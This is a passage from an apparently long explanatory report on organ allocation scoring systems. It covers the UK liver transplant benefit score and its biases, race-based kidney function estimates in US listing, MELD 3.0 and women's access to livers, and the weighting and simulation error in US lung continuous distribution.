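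Raj and colleagues offered a clinical reason for the low priority. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' article, they argued in a reply in *The Lancet* that younger people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify giving some of them lower priority, but not a formula in which the tumour itself appears to prolong life. The argument about recurrence concerns survival after a transplant, whereas the anomaly was in the prediction for patients who never receive one.

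On 4 October 2022 NHSBT updated the score's weights and underlying survival curves to try to correct the bias against cancer patients, but it kept the five-year horizon. In April 2025 patient groups were still asking NHSBT whether the correction had worked.

### Two smaller changes

The monitoring report also records a software fault. When NHSBT introduced new schemes for kidneys and pancreases on 11 September 2019, an untested change to the liver software also went live. It altered how many patients appeared by name on the lists for new livers, and NHSBT removed it eight days later. The liver formula had not changed, so a review of its equations would not have revealed the problem.

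The other change was deliberate. The updated models for patients without cancer included whether someone was in hospital, because this was a statistically significant predictor of survival. On 23 May 2023, after discussions in two of its advisory committees, NHSBT set the weight of that factor to zero. Inpatient status is still among the 16 recipient characteristics listed in the 2025 policy, so a patient could reasonably believe that being admitted to hospital would affect the score. The list also includes donor type, which currently makes no difference because only one type of liver goes through the TBS.

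Narayanan and colleagues make a broader complaint about such lists. NHSBT's public explanations listed the inputs prominently, but nobody could have discovered the bias against younger patients from them. Including age in a formula that estimates years of life gained should normally help younger patients, but here it hurt them because the formula counted only five years of benefit.

### How the faults came to light

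A patient group identified the problem with the five-year cap in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It wrote in a consultation response that the cap "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients" because it counted five years of gain instead of a lifetime's. The group added that young adults would have to compete directly with everyone else on the adult list, and that long waits could deprive them of a career or the chance to start a family.

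It is unclear why NHSBT went ahead without dealing with this. Narayanan and colleagues think the developers may not have realized how large the effect would be. They also say the simulations run before launch showed clear signs that the score was not working as intended. Allen and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the scheme, discussed the five-year cap as a limitation in their 2024 paper but did not mention that it disadvantaged younger patients.

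In March 2023, Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) brought the cancer anomaly to a wider medical audience in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, and called for greater transparency. NHSBT had already updated the score by then. The same researchers later took part in the study of Scottish patients, published in May 2024.

The *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions who needed a liver. She learned of the score by accident. According to Narayanan and colleagues' account of the investigation, her own liver doctors knew little about the score, and the health service repeatedly said that she would not understand the explanation. Doctors could not override the score, and patients could not appeal against it.

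Meredith eventually found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who co-wrote the letter, and used it to see how the score treated people of different ages. A patient can do this without understanding regression, by entering their own details, changing the age and looking at the result. Much the same test exposed the cancer anomaly.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that it was "impossible" for patients under 45 to "score high enough" to get priority, however ill they were. The Scottish study supports the weaker claim that younger patients could reach a high score, but many had to become far sicker than older patients first.

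### Whether the scheme saved lives

The case for the score is based on deaths among people waiting for a transplant. Allen and colleagues chose a formula by fitting their models to past records, then simulating who would have received each liver in a separate group of patients. They compared ranking patients by survival without a transplant, survival after one, and the difference between the two. Ranking by the difference gave the best results on waiting-list deaths and years of life.

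In the first two years after the launch, deaths on the list fell significantly compared with the period before (p < 0.0001), and patients lived longer from the day they joined it (p = 0.005). Survival after transplants did not get worse. These results match the goals that the working group was given in 2013. One benefit of the redistribution towards older patients was that death rates on the waiting list became more equal across age groups, which suggests that the old system had left older patients in greater danger.

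A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the score, because the UK moved from regional to national offers on the same day. A very sick patient in one region could now receive a liver from another. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national offers, together with a better measure of urgency, explain most of the improvement. A national list ranked by UKELD might have achieved something similar, but nobody tried it.

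The longer record is less impressive than the first two years. NHSBT's monitoring report groups patients by the year they joined the list.

| Outcome for adults on the non-emergency list | Before the scheme | After the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Died or became too ill for a transplant within one year | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Died or became too ill for a transplant within two years | 12–14% | 9–14% |

Some groups did much better than patients under the old system, while at least one did slightly worse. The pandemic disrupted donation and surgery during this period, and the supply of livers affects results under any formula. Of the people who joined the waiting list in 2023–24, 61 per cent received a transplant within a year, near the bottom of the range of 59 to 74 per cent since the scheme began. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly.

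None of these figures can settle the argument about age. A liver that gives a 62-year-old 14 extra years and one that gives a 30-year-old 30 extra years each count as one death avoided, and both recipients count as alive in the one-year survival figures. NHSBT could meet its target for deaths on the list while losing years of life that it had also promised to gain. To detect that loss, it would have to estimate lifetime survival, which the developers left out for lack of data.

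### What the 2025 review recommended

NHSBT began a formal review to decide whether to keep or change the scheme. According to the charity British Liver Trust, doctors, nurses, patients and members of the public contributed, and the recommendations would go to NHSBT's medical director and senior managers, who make the final decision. In April 2025 seven patient organizations sent a joint response. They accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list, but asked NHSBT to reconsider the weight given to age, use the longer follow-up now available, include quality of life, and publish a peer-reviewed explanation of the calculation.

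Narayanan and colleagues had suggested other ways to reduce the bias. NHSBT could collect better data, constrain the formula so that recipients' ages roughly matched what society considered fair, or stop using age. They disliked the last option because removing a sensitive input often does little good, as the care-management score showed by disadvantaging Black patients without using race. But the liver score is different because it uses age directly, and patients with identical blood tests can receive very different scores because of their ages.

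By September the review committee had a draft that went further than adjusting the horizon. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood, describes its main proposals:

- a simpler score based on need, which would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
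- an appeals process for individual patients
- a calculator that patients and doctors could use to check a score
- a single system for all diagnoses, with standard extra points for groups that the main score treats unfairly.

A score based on need would remove the penalty for being young, but it would also give up the original aim of ranking patients by benefit. If the 30-year-old and the 62-year-old had the same blood tests, symptoms and quality of life, they would have equal priority, and the 16 additional years the younger one stood to gain would not count. Since the TBS had been measuring mostly urgency, the proposed score would at least make that choice explicit. Quality of life will be difficult to measure, however. PSC Support wanted it included but agreed with the committee that validated tools were lacking.

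The charity was also worried about delay, noting that some changes to the current scheme that NHSBT's advisers had agreed had gone unimplemented for more than five years. Until a new system had been shown to work, it wanted centres to keep control of the livers that the TBS does not allocate, because doctors had been using them to help patients whom the TBS ranked too low.

In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians were working out what effect the recommendations would have, according to its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). The following month, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that implementation would begin. One of the two people in charge of it was Ian Rowe, who had co-written the letter that drew attention to the cancer anomaly.

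## US kidney and liver lists: a blood test that misread Black patients and women

The fault in the US kidney and liver waiting lists lay in how their rules used the level of creatinine in a patient's blood. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. A high level usually means that the kidneys are failing, but people with more muscle also produce more creatinine, so two patients with the same level may have kidneys in quite different condition.

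The kidney calculation included an adjustment for race that made many Black patients appear healthier than they were. The US transplant network (OPTN) banned the use of race in that calculation in 2022. The liver formula had a similar effect on women because it did not adjust for sex, and OPTN added sex to the formula in 2023.

### When the kidney clock starts

Doctors describe kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly takes hours, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, age and sex. An adult on the US kidney list begins to gain waiting time when the GFR is 20 millilitres a minute or less, or from the start of regular dialysis if that came earlier (Howell 2023, *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*). The average wait for a kidney is three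 to five years, WTOP reports, and longer waits earn higher priority.

Before 2021, laboratories typically reported two estimates of kidney function, one for people who identified as Black and one for everyone else, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive. An equation introduced in 2009 made the estimate for Black patients about 16 per cent higher. Patients start to gain waiting time when their reported estimate falls to 20. A White patient whose creatinine, age and sex give an estimate of 18 therefore gains waiting time, but a Black patient with the same results is reported at 20.9 and gains none until the unadjusted estimate falls to about 17.2. For a patient losing 2 millilitres a minute each year, falling from 20 to 17.2 takes about 17 months.

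Dialysis starts a patient's waiting time whatever the kidney function estimate, so the race adjustment did the most harm to people who joined the list before they needed dialysis. The equations also contributed to delays in referring Black patients to kidney specialists, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*. The list does not record these delays.

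The adjustment was based on studies that had found higher average creatinine in people who identified as Black, which researchers often attributed to muscle. If the difference had nothing to do with the kidneys, an equation that ignored race would make Black patients seem sicker than they were. To correct for this, the developers raised the estimate for Black patients by an average amount. Although the increase was supposed to account for muscle, a muscular Black man and a frail one of the same age got the same percentage increase.

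In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the practice, and it recommended an equation without race. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* records that the OPTN adopted the recommendation in June 2022. From 27 July, transplant centres could no longer use an estimate that included race. Unlike the care-management score, the old equation used race directly, so removing race changed Black patients' results at once.

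### Whether the new estimates are more accurate

Removing race from the equation made the calculation the same for everyone, but it did not remove the average difference in creatinine. Suppose that at one creatinine level, the true GFR averages 21 in Black patients and 19 in other patients of the same age and sex. An equation without race has to give both groups the same estimate. If that estimate is 20, it is too low for the average Black patient and too high for the average patient in the other group.

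Compared with directly measured GFR, the 2009 equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function on average. The race-free equation that replaced it in 2021 tends to underestimate Black patients' kidney function and overestimate everyone else's. Opponents of the change could therefore argue that it made the estimates less accurate for patients who are not Black, while supporters could reply that the old equation's error had delayed Black patients' treatment.

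Which error matters more depends on how the estimate is used. A low estimate of kidney function helps a patient on the waiting list because their waiting time starts counting earlier. But if a doctor uses the same estimate to set a drug dose, the patient may get too little medicine.

The blood level of cystatin C depends less on muscle than that of creatinine, and equations that combine the two are more accurate without using race. But fewer laboratories measure cystatin C, and the OPTN's liver committee rejected it for that reason, according to *Improving Liver Allocation* (Cafarella, 2022).

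### Giving back lost waiting time

The ban did not correct late starting dates for Black patients already on the list. A second policy, in force from 5 January 2023, required every kidney transplant centre to identify these patients. Staff searched old medical records for the first date on which a race-free estimate would have been 20 or below, then applied to the OPTN for an earlier starting date. UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023) gave centres until 3 January 2024 to finish and required them to notify all their listed candidates.

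Evans, a 29-year-old patient from Philadelphia, described reading the notice repeatedly. "How could this happen?" Evans asked in WHYY's *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney*.

Centres were slow at first. Howell reports 6,103 completed corrections in the first six months, but only 12 of 232 active kidney programmes had confirmed that their review was complete. A quarter of the patients in Howell's early figures gained more than 2.8 years of waiting time, and one gained 16.4. According to HealthDay's summary of a study by Khazanchi and colleagues, 21,119 candidates had received a median of 1.7 years by June 2025, or 51,061 years in total.

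The remedy depended on old records, which many patients did not have. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. By April 2024, 109 had received credit for extra waiting time, but 104 lacked the laboratory results needed to prove their case. Another 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. The policy did not cover people whose doctors had never referred them for a transplant.

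Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the correction among 181,314 candidates, 31.1 per cent of them Black. The correction was associated with 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The study was not a randomized trial, but other national data are consistent with this result. According to the *OPTN/SRTR 2023 Annual Data Report* (2025), Black adults had the largest increase of any racial or ethnic group in transplants from deceased donors in 2023.

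The evidence on deaths is weaker. Howell found that deaths among Black candidates fell from 4.99 to 4.42 per 100 patient-years in the year after the ban on race-based estimates, but they also fell in every other group. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports that transplant rates have begun to decline after their initial rise. Experts blame continuing obstacles to getting on the list, which a one-off credit could not be expected to remove.

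### How MELD underestimated women's risk

Creatinine affects the liver list through MELD, the score based on laboratory results that the US has used since 2002. MELD predicts the risk of dying within 90 days without a transplant, and the patients at greatest risk come first. Its original formula was

MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a pigment that builds up when the liver fails, and the INR rises as blood takes longer to clot. The score includes creatinine because kidney failure is a dangerous complication of liver disease. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm (ln) of each test result, each doubling of a result adds a fixed number of points, which is 6.6 for creatinine. Scores run from 6 to 40. In 2016 the OPTN added sodium, since a low level also predicts death, and called the new version MELD-Na.

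Women have less muscle than men on average, so a woman usually has worse kidney function than a man with the same creatinine. Suppose a woman with a level of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre and a man with a level of 1.5 have equally damaged kidneys. The original formula gives the man 2.1 more points. Cafarella cites earlier research that found women scored 1 to 2.4 points lower than men with similar kidney function.

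MELD, though an objective score, widened the gap between women and men in access to liver transplants. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* reports that women were 9 per cent less likely than men to receive a transplant before MELD and 14 per cent less likely afterwards. A later US study found that women on the list were 8.6 per cent more likely to die than men (Healio, 2022). The surgeon Julie Heimbach told Healio that creatinine was the main cause, but that short patients also had trouble getting livers and that patients with liver cancer, most of them men, had received too much priority.

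### What MELD 3.0 changed

MELD 3.0, which took effect on 13 July 2023, was mainly an attempt to correct the creatinine problem. Its developers fitted a new model to the survival of adults who joined the list between 2016 and 2018:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

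The new formula gives women 1.33 extra points, adds albumin, a protein made by the liver, and caps creatinine at 3.0 instead of 4.0. In the example above, if both patients have normal sodium and albumin, the man's lead falls from 2.1 points to 1.2. He still leads partly because a given rise in creatinine now adds more points.

Overall accuracy barely changed with MELD 3.0. The C-statistic, the proportion of pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly by risk, rose from 0.862 to 0.869. But among patients who died on the list, MELD 3.0 moved a net 14.9 per cent of women into a higher score band, compared with 4.1 per cent of men. The choice of label in the care-management score also had a small effect on accuracy and a larger one on who got priority.

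Cafarella reports that the committee knew muscle was the real problem but considered it too hard to measure objectively, so it used sex as a substitute. Some commenters on the proposal objected that a muscular woman would get the points and a man with little muscle would not. Sex is a rough substitute for muscle. For example, the committee found no difference in deaths or body size between boys and girls aged 12 to 17, so it gave the 1.33 points to both.

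Albumin raised a different concern because doctors can give it by infusion, which temporarily raises the patient's level and lowers the score. The American Society of Transplantation and others worried that some doctors might withhold infusions from patients who needed them, to keep those patients high on the list. The formula limits this incentive by giving albumin less weight as creatinine rises. Low albumin can add up to four points when creatinine is normal, but almost nothing when creatinine reaches 2.5. The committee also expected doctors to treat patients properly, as they already did with clotting problems that raise the INR.

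### Exceptions for patients the formula misjudges

Some patients are in danger for reasons that no version of MELD measures. A person with liver cancer may have nearly normal blood tests and a low score while the tumour is becoming too advanced for a transplant. A transplant centre can request an exception, which would give such a patient a higher score than the formula does.

According to McDermott's *Updates to National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Guidance & Further Alignment* (2025), patients who meet set criteria for any of nine diagnoses get an exception automatically, and the National Liver Review Board has judged the other requests since May 2019. The board is drawn from liver transplant doctors and surgeons across the country. If it refuses a request, the centre can appeal to a panel of nine randomly selected members, according to OPTN's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review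 Board*.

Most exception scores depend on the median MELD score of recent recipients near the donor's hospital. If that median is 28, a patient approved for three points below it gets 25. This keeps most exception patients behind those with the highest calculated scores and adjusts their priority to local competition.

The board's decisions to override the formula also need to be consistent. Its adult guidance recommended scores for only five diagnoses, so reviewers could give different scores to people with the same condition. In 2025 the committee proposed a recommended score for every diagnosis, usually three points below the median, or the median for severe cases.

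Exceptions can help individual patients while disadvantaging a group. When exceptions gave liver cancer patients too much priority, men benefited more because they have higher rates of the disease. A large number of exceptions can also be a sign that a formula is failing. Cafarella notes that almost two-thirds of children under 12 on the liver list had an exception score. The children's formula, unchanged since 2002, underestimated their risk of death by as much as 17 per cent. One reason was that some seriously undersized children narrowly missed the cut-off for poor growth, which would have given them six or seven more points. The 2023 reform replaced the cut-off with a continuous scale.

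### Whether MELD 3.0 closed the gap

Women did much better in the first year of MELD 3.0. The table compares the year before the change with the year after it, using figures from *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (Plasencia, 2025). The last row divides deaths and removals by the number of people who spent any time on the list that year.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
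|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants per 100 patient-years | 78.7 | 112.0 | 92.4 | 108.9 |
| Deaths and removals as too sick, per 100 patient-years | 19.5 | 20.6 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| Share of candidates who died or became too sick | 8.8% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 6.9% |

Women went from a much lower transplant rate than men to a slightly higher one. Deaths and removals among women fell from 712 to 667, but quicker transplants cut the total time women spent waiting by 11 per cent. As a result, their rate of death or removal, shown in the second row, rose, although the increase was not statistically significant. By either measure, women were still more likely than men to die or become too sick.

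*Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women*, from the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases, reports that an early study by Kwong also found a smaller gap between women and men. The proportion who died or became too sick for a transplant within 90 days fell from 14.4 to 9.1 per cent among women and from 9.9 to 7.7 per cent among men. Some of the improvement came from new technology that made more livers usable, which helped both sexes.

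Later studies are less encouraging. Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, used men as a comparison group to separate the effect of the new formula from changes that affected everyone. When MELD 3.0 began, women's odds of a transplant improved by 36 per cent relative to men's. After three months the relative improvement was 18 per cent, and by September 2024, according to the model's estimates, it had reversed. The abstract gives no reason for the decline.

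Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, call MELD 3.0 a failure at closing the survival gap between women and men, but their figures are less clear-cut. The gap roughly halved after the change, from 0.95 to 0.51 percentage points, while survival got worse for both sexes. The share of patients who survived 180 days on the list fell from 92.9 to 92.3 per cent for women and from 93.9 to 92.8 per cent for men.

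The comparison also has problems. The paper describes both groups as covering 443 days of new listings, but the dates it gives span about 11 months before the change and nearly 14 months after it. The study stopped following patients when they left the list, which would leave out deaths among people removed because they were too sick. It is poor evidence that MELD 3.0 had no effect on the gap, though it is good evidence that a gap remains.

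Height probably explains much of the remaining gap between women and men. A large liver may not fit a small patient, so short people have fewer suitable donors. When Tanaka and colleagues adjusted for height, the difference in transplant rates between women and men disappeared. The committee had considered height for MELD 3.0 but found it was linked more closely to getting a transplant than to the risk of dying. Because MELD was supposed to predict death, the committee used sex instead.

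That choice fits the score's purpose, but however accurately the score predicts death, some livers will be too large for small patients. In Plasencia's figures, transplant rates rose at every height, yet people 150 centimetres or shorter still received transplants at a rate 25 per cent below that of people 176 centimetres or taller. Di Napoli and colleagues cite an estimate that one or two more points for the shortest 8 per cent of women would reduce their deaths. Extra points would bring these women more offers, though some of the livers would still be too big. The committee left matching donors and recipients by size to a later reform of liver allocation.

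## US lung allocation: setting the weights of competing aims

The score that ranks US lung candidates, unlike MELD, includes height as well as urgency, survival after the transplant and several other factors. OPTN introduced this system, called continuous distribution, on 9 March 2023. The score is a weighted sum, and to set the weights OPTN consulted patients and professionals, then tested several options in a simulation. An error in the simulation hid a problem that reduced transplants for people with blood group O.

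### How the points add up

The previous system sorted candidates into categories and offered lungs to one category after another. Continuous distribution instead gives each candidate a single score out of 100, which the computer recalculates for every donor. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the original weights and those in force since 7 May 2026.

| What earns points | Weight at launch | Weight since May 2026 |
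|---|---|---|
| Urgency: expected survival over one year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biological matching: blood type, antibodies and height, in equal shares | 15 | 14.17 |
| Access: mostly for candidates who joined the list before age 18, the rest for past living donors | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement: distance between the donor's hospital and the candidate's | 10 | 15 |

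At launch, the formulas for the two survival factors were

urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − W/365) − 1) / 24

post-transplant points = 25 × P / 1,826

where W is the number of days the candidate can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, and P is the number in the first five years after one. The urgency curve is steep. A candidate who can expect to live half the year gets 4.2 points, and only someone on the point of death gets close to 25.

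Suppose a donor with blood type O becomes available and two adults are compatible. The type O candidate has a W of 240 days and a P of 1,410, and is 700 nautical miles away. The type A candidate has a W of 330 and a P of 1,450, and is 20 nautical miles away. If they tie on everything else, the launch formulas give these scores:

| | Type O candidate | Type A candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 2.10 | 0.38 |
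| Survival after the transplant | 19.30 | 19.85 |
| Blood type | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Distance | 7.90 | 9.99 |
| **Total** | **29.76** | **30.27** |

The type A candidate gets the first offer, despite being less ill and able to accept lungs from many more donors.

Points for predicted survival after transplant make up most of both candidates' totals but differ little between the two. Such small differences are typical. Among the adults in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025), predicted post-transplant survival had a standard deviation of about 100 days, or 1.4 points, so it has little effect on the order of candidates, as in the UK liver score. *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* (Valapour, Masotti and colleagues) found no clear trend favouring candidates with longer predicted survival among those who received lungs in 2024.

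### How OPTN chose the weights

OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty published in 1977. Each participant compares factors two at a time and states how much more important one is than the other. The method then calculates the weights that best fit all the answers.

Suppose someone considers urgency twice as important as post-transplant survival, survival twice as important as distance, and urgency three times as important as distance. These answers are slightly inconsistent, since the first two imply that urgency is four times as important as distance. With three factors, the method takes the geometric mean of each factor's ratios, counting its ratio to itself as 1. Urgency gets the cube root of 1 × 2 × 3, which is 1.82, while survival gets 1 and distance 0.55. The weights are then scaled to add up to 100, giving 54, 30 and 16 per cent.

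The participants included surgeons, patients, donor families and administrators. Their answers helped to settle the weight for biological matching, but OPTN's lung committee wanted to see the likely effects before setting the weights for urgency, post-transplant survival and distance. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses national transplant data, ran the simulations in 2021. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) reports that the simulations tested weights of 10, 15 and 20 per cent for distance, with urgency given either the same weight as post-transplant survival or twice as much. OPTN adopted 10 per cent for distance and equal weights for urgency and post-transplant survival.

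### Objections to asking people for weights

Anagnostides and colleagues argue that participants have reasons to answer strategically. Small rural centres gain and large urban centres lose when organs travel further, so staff at either may misstate how much they think distance should matter. If the organizers average the answers, someone who wants a weight of 20 per cent and expects others to say 10 has reason to ask for much more than 20. The researchers cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that any reasonable voting rule for choosing among three or more options is open to this kind of manipulation. The theorem also applies to other ways of consulting people, so it is a weak reason to reject this one.

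Comparing factors in pairs also requires people to imagine that everything else is equal, although the factors are often correlated. In 2024, candidates with the lowest predicted post-transplant survival died on the waiting list at nearly three times the rate of those with the highest. A participant who gives more weight to urgency therefore also favours people who will probably die sooner after a transplant. The method is also burdensome because covering all nine components of the launch score would take 36 comparisons.

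The most important objection is that OPTN should have asked about ends rather than means. A patient can say whether it matters more to prevent deaths on the list or to give every blood group an equal chance, but can't be expected to know whether equal chances require half a point for blood type or five, since that depends on who is waiting and which donors become available. Anagnostides and colleagues would ask people which outcomes they want and use a computer to find the policy that best achieves them. They suggest combining the conflicting answers by borrowing from methods that train AI systems on human feedback.

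A tentative survey for the future heart score shows how hard it is to set weights. Participants gave past living donors 13.9 per cent of the weight. They may have wanted to reward a sacrifice or to encourage more people to donate, and those aims could call for different policies. The weight is also a poor guide to how many people it would affect. In lung allocation, where past donors get up to 5 points, fewer than ten had joined the list by the time OPTN published its *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*, and all had received transplants.

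Even so, the exercise made choices public that the old categories had obscured. Anyone can now look up how many points a factor is worth, calculate a score and object to it. The committee also treated people's answers as a starting point and used simulations to examine outcomes, which partly does what Anagnostides and colleagues want. Asking about goals would not stop strategic answers, because an urban centre could exaggerate the importance of low travel costs just as easily. It would also make the policy depend more heavily on simulation, the part of the process that failed for blood group O.

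### Why candidates with blood group O lost out

People with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors, who make up about half of all donors, but people of any blood type can accept type O lungs. The old system protected type O candidates by generally offering lungs to people with the donor's blood type before people with other compatible types. Continuous distribution dropped that rule and relied on points instead.

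There were too few points to do the job. OPTN used one curve for blood type, antibodies and height:

points = 5 × (100^x − 1) / 99

where x is the proportion of donors the candidate cannot accept. The curve rises slowly at first, so that most of the points go to people who are incompatible with nearly every donor. That suits some patients with many antibodies, but x never exceeds about 0.5 for blood type. Type O candidates therefore got 0.455 points, and nobody could earn more, although blood type had an official weight of 5.

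The committee considered giving type O candidates more priority but decided against it. In the simulation, their transplant rate rose under every policy tested, so extra points might have been unfair to other candidates. The committee did add transplants by blood type to the results it would monitor after the launch.

The first monitoring report came out in July 2023. Transplants for type O candidates fell from 308 in the three months before the launch to 276 in the three months after, while transplants for every other blood type rose. Type O recipients' share of all transplants fell from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent, although about half the people on the list had type O blood. The share of lungs from type O donors that went to type O recipients fell from 86.3 to 67.5 per cent.

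Type O candidates were no more urgent than others when they joined the list, but they were more urgent by the time they received a transplant, evidently because they got sicker while they waited.

SRTR then found the mistake in its simulation, which had let candidates receive lungs from donors of any blood type. Simulated type O candidates had been getting type A and type B lungs that would be dangerous for real type O patients. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* explains that the real matching system correctly screened out incompatible donors. Testing that software would therefore not have exposed the problem.

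OPTN changed the blood type points on 27 September 2023, less than seven months after the launch. It rescaled the curve so that the hardest type to match received the full 5 points, and made it less steep. Type B candidates then received 2.24 points, type A 0.30 and type AB none. In the example above, the type O candidate moves ahead, 34.30 points to 30.53.

The committee checked the change in two ways before making it. A team associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran an older simulator with the blood type error corrected, and SRTR re-sorted real candidate lists from the first months of the new system. Both checks indicated that type O candidates would receive transplants while less ill.

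The correction helped only partly. Lyden and colleagues compared periods of about six and a half months before and after it, adjusting for urgency, height and other differences between candidates. The transplant rate for type O candidates rose by 29 per cent, from 40 to 52 per cent of the type A rate before the correction.

They also estimated that if the new points had applied from the launch, type O candidates would have received about 58 more transplants and had 4.6 fewer deaths, while types A and B combined would have had 4.8 more. The correction made access fairer, but on these estimates total deaths would have stayed at about 105.

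The correction also narrowed the gap in transplant rates between taller and shorter candidates. OPTN had not been aiming for this, but changing one part of a weighted sum alters how much every other part matters. Before the change, a candidate 175 centimetres tall received a transplant at 1.65 times the rate of one 160 centimetres tall, and afterwards at 1.42 times.

### Deaths and transplants under the new score

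Overall, lung candidates have done better since the launch. In the first year, the transplant rate rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent*. The rate of deaths and of removals from the waiting list for being too sick fell from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. OPTN's 18-month report found no change in survival six months after a transplant.

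Results over a longer period are more mixed. Valapour and colleagues report 351.7 adult transplants per 100 patient-years in 2024, the highest rate so far. Deaths before a transplant fell to 13.4 per 100 patient-years in 2023, then rose to 16.2 in 2024. The researchers suggest the 2023 figure may have been unusually low because the new system quickly gave transplants to many of the sickest people, leaving a healthier group on the list for a time. If so, the first-year results overstate the lasting benefit.

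More donors also became available during these years, so the score cannot account for the whole rise in transplants. It probably helped the sickest candidates by bringing them lungs from further away. A study described by RT Magazine found that the most urgent 5 per cent were three times less likely to die on the waiting list than under the system in use before 2017, though that comparison also includes the effects of earlier reforms. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review, reports that early studies also found more transplants and fewer deaths on the list.

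Type O candidates still had the lowest transplant rate in 2024, at 271.4 per 100 patient-years, compared with 907.9 for type AB. In October 2025 the lung committee planned to change the blood type points again (OPTN 2025, meeting summary), after simulations showed that a different scale could narrow the gap further. The board told the committee to deal with distance first.

### More weight for distance

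The median distance between donor and transplant hospitals had risen from 193 nautical miles before the launch to 417 in late 2023. Long distances bring more transplant centres to the top of each list and make offers harder to arrange. HRSA had also found that OPOs bypassed the ranked list for lungs more often after the launch. The board hoped that giving nearby candidates more priority would reduce this.

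In November 2025 the OPTN board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight of placement from 10 to 15 per cent as an emergency measure. The committee's modelling had linked weights above 15 per cent to more deaths on the waiting list. According to the summary of the board meeting (OPTN, 2025), all the committee's members were uncomfortable with making any change at that point because organ procurement organizations were already following the list more closely. They recommended 15 per cent only if the board decided it had to act.

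The policy changed more than the official weight suggests, because the board also adopted a new distance scale. A centre 1,000 nautical miles away used to receive 72 per cent of the available placement points and now receives 25 per cent. In the example above, the type A candidate's advantage for being closer grows from 2.1 points to 6.6, which puts that candidate ahead again, 34.27 to 33.18. The change in distance points therefore outweighs the correction for blood type.

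The change took effect before public consultation, which ran until July 2026. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) strongly opposed it. The society objected that OPTN had not completed modelling that the lung committee had requested, and that by November 2025 OPOs were bypassing the lung list no more often than before continuous distribution. A study reported by RT Magazine estimated that the extra weight on distance could displace nearly 24 per cent of the highest-priority candidates. The emergency rule expires after 12 months unless the board adopts or replaces it.

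### Other organs

OPTN's board decided in 2018 that its organ committees should move towards continuous distribution (resolution quoted in OPTN, 2021), but lungs were still the only organ allocated this way in early 2026. Work on other organs had stalled by November 2025, when board members discussed restarting it. The proposed heart score, which would replace six priority tiers, did not yet have final weights, according to *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026).

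Zilberstein and colleagues doubt that any fixed set of weights will work well, because a weighted sum is based only on the organ available now. Suppose a type O heart would do slightly more good for a type AB patient than for a type O patient. Under a score based only on immediate benefit, the type AB patient gets it. If the next heart is type A, the type O patient cannot use it, but the type AB patient could have. Both could have received a heart if the first had gone to the type O patient.

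One model was trained to imitate an allocator that knew which donors and patients would arrive next. In tests on past heart data, it achieved 95 per cent of the benefit possible with perfect foresight, measured in years of life gained. This is much closer to specifying a goal and letting a computer work out how to reach it. Before anyone used such a model for real patients, its simulator would need to check whether each simulated transplant could actually take place, which the lung simulation did not do.

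## Heart allocation: priority tied to treatment, and how doctors responded

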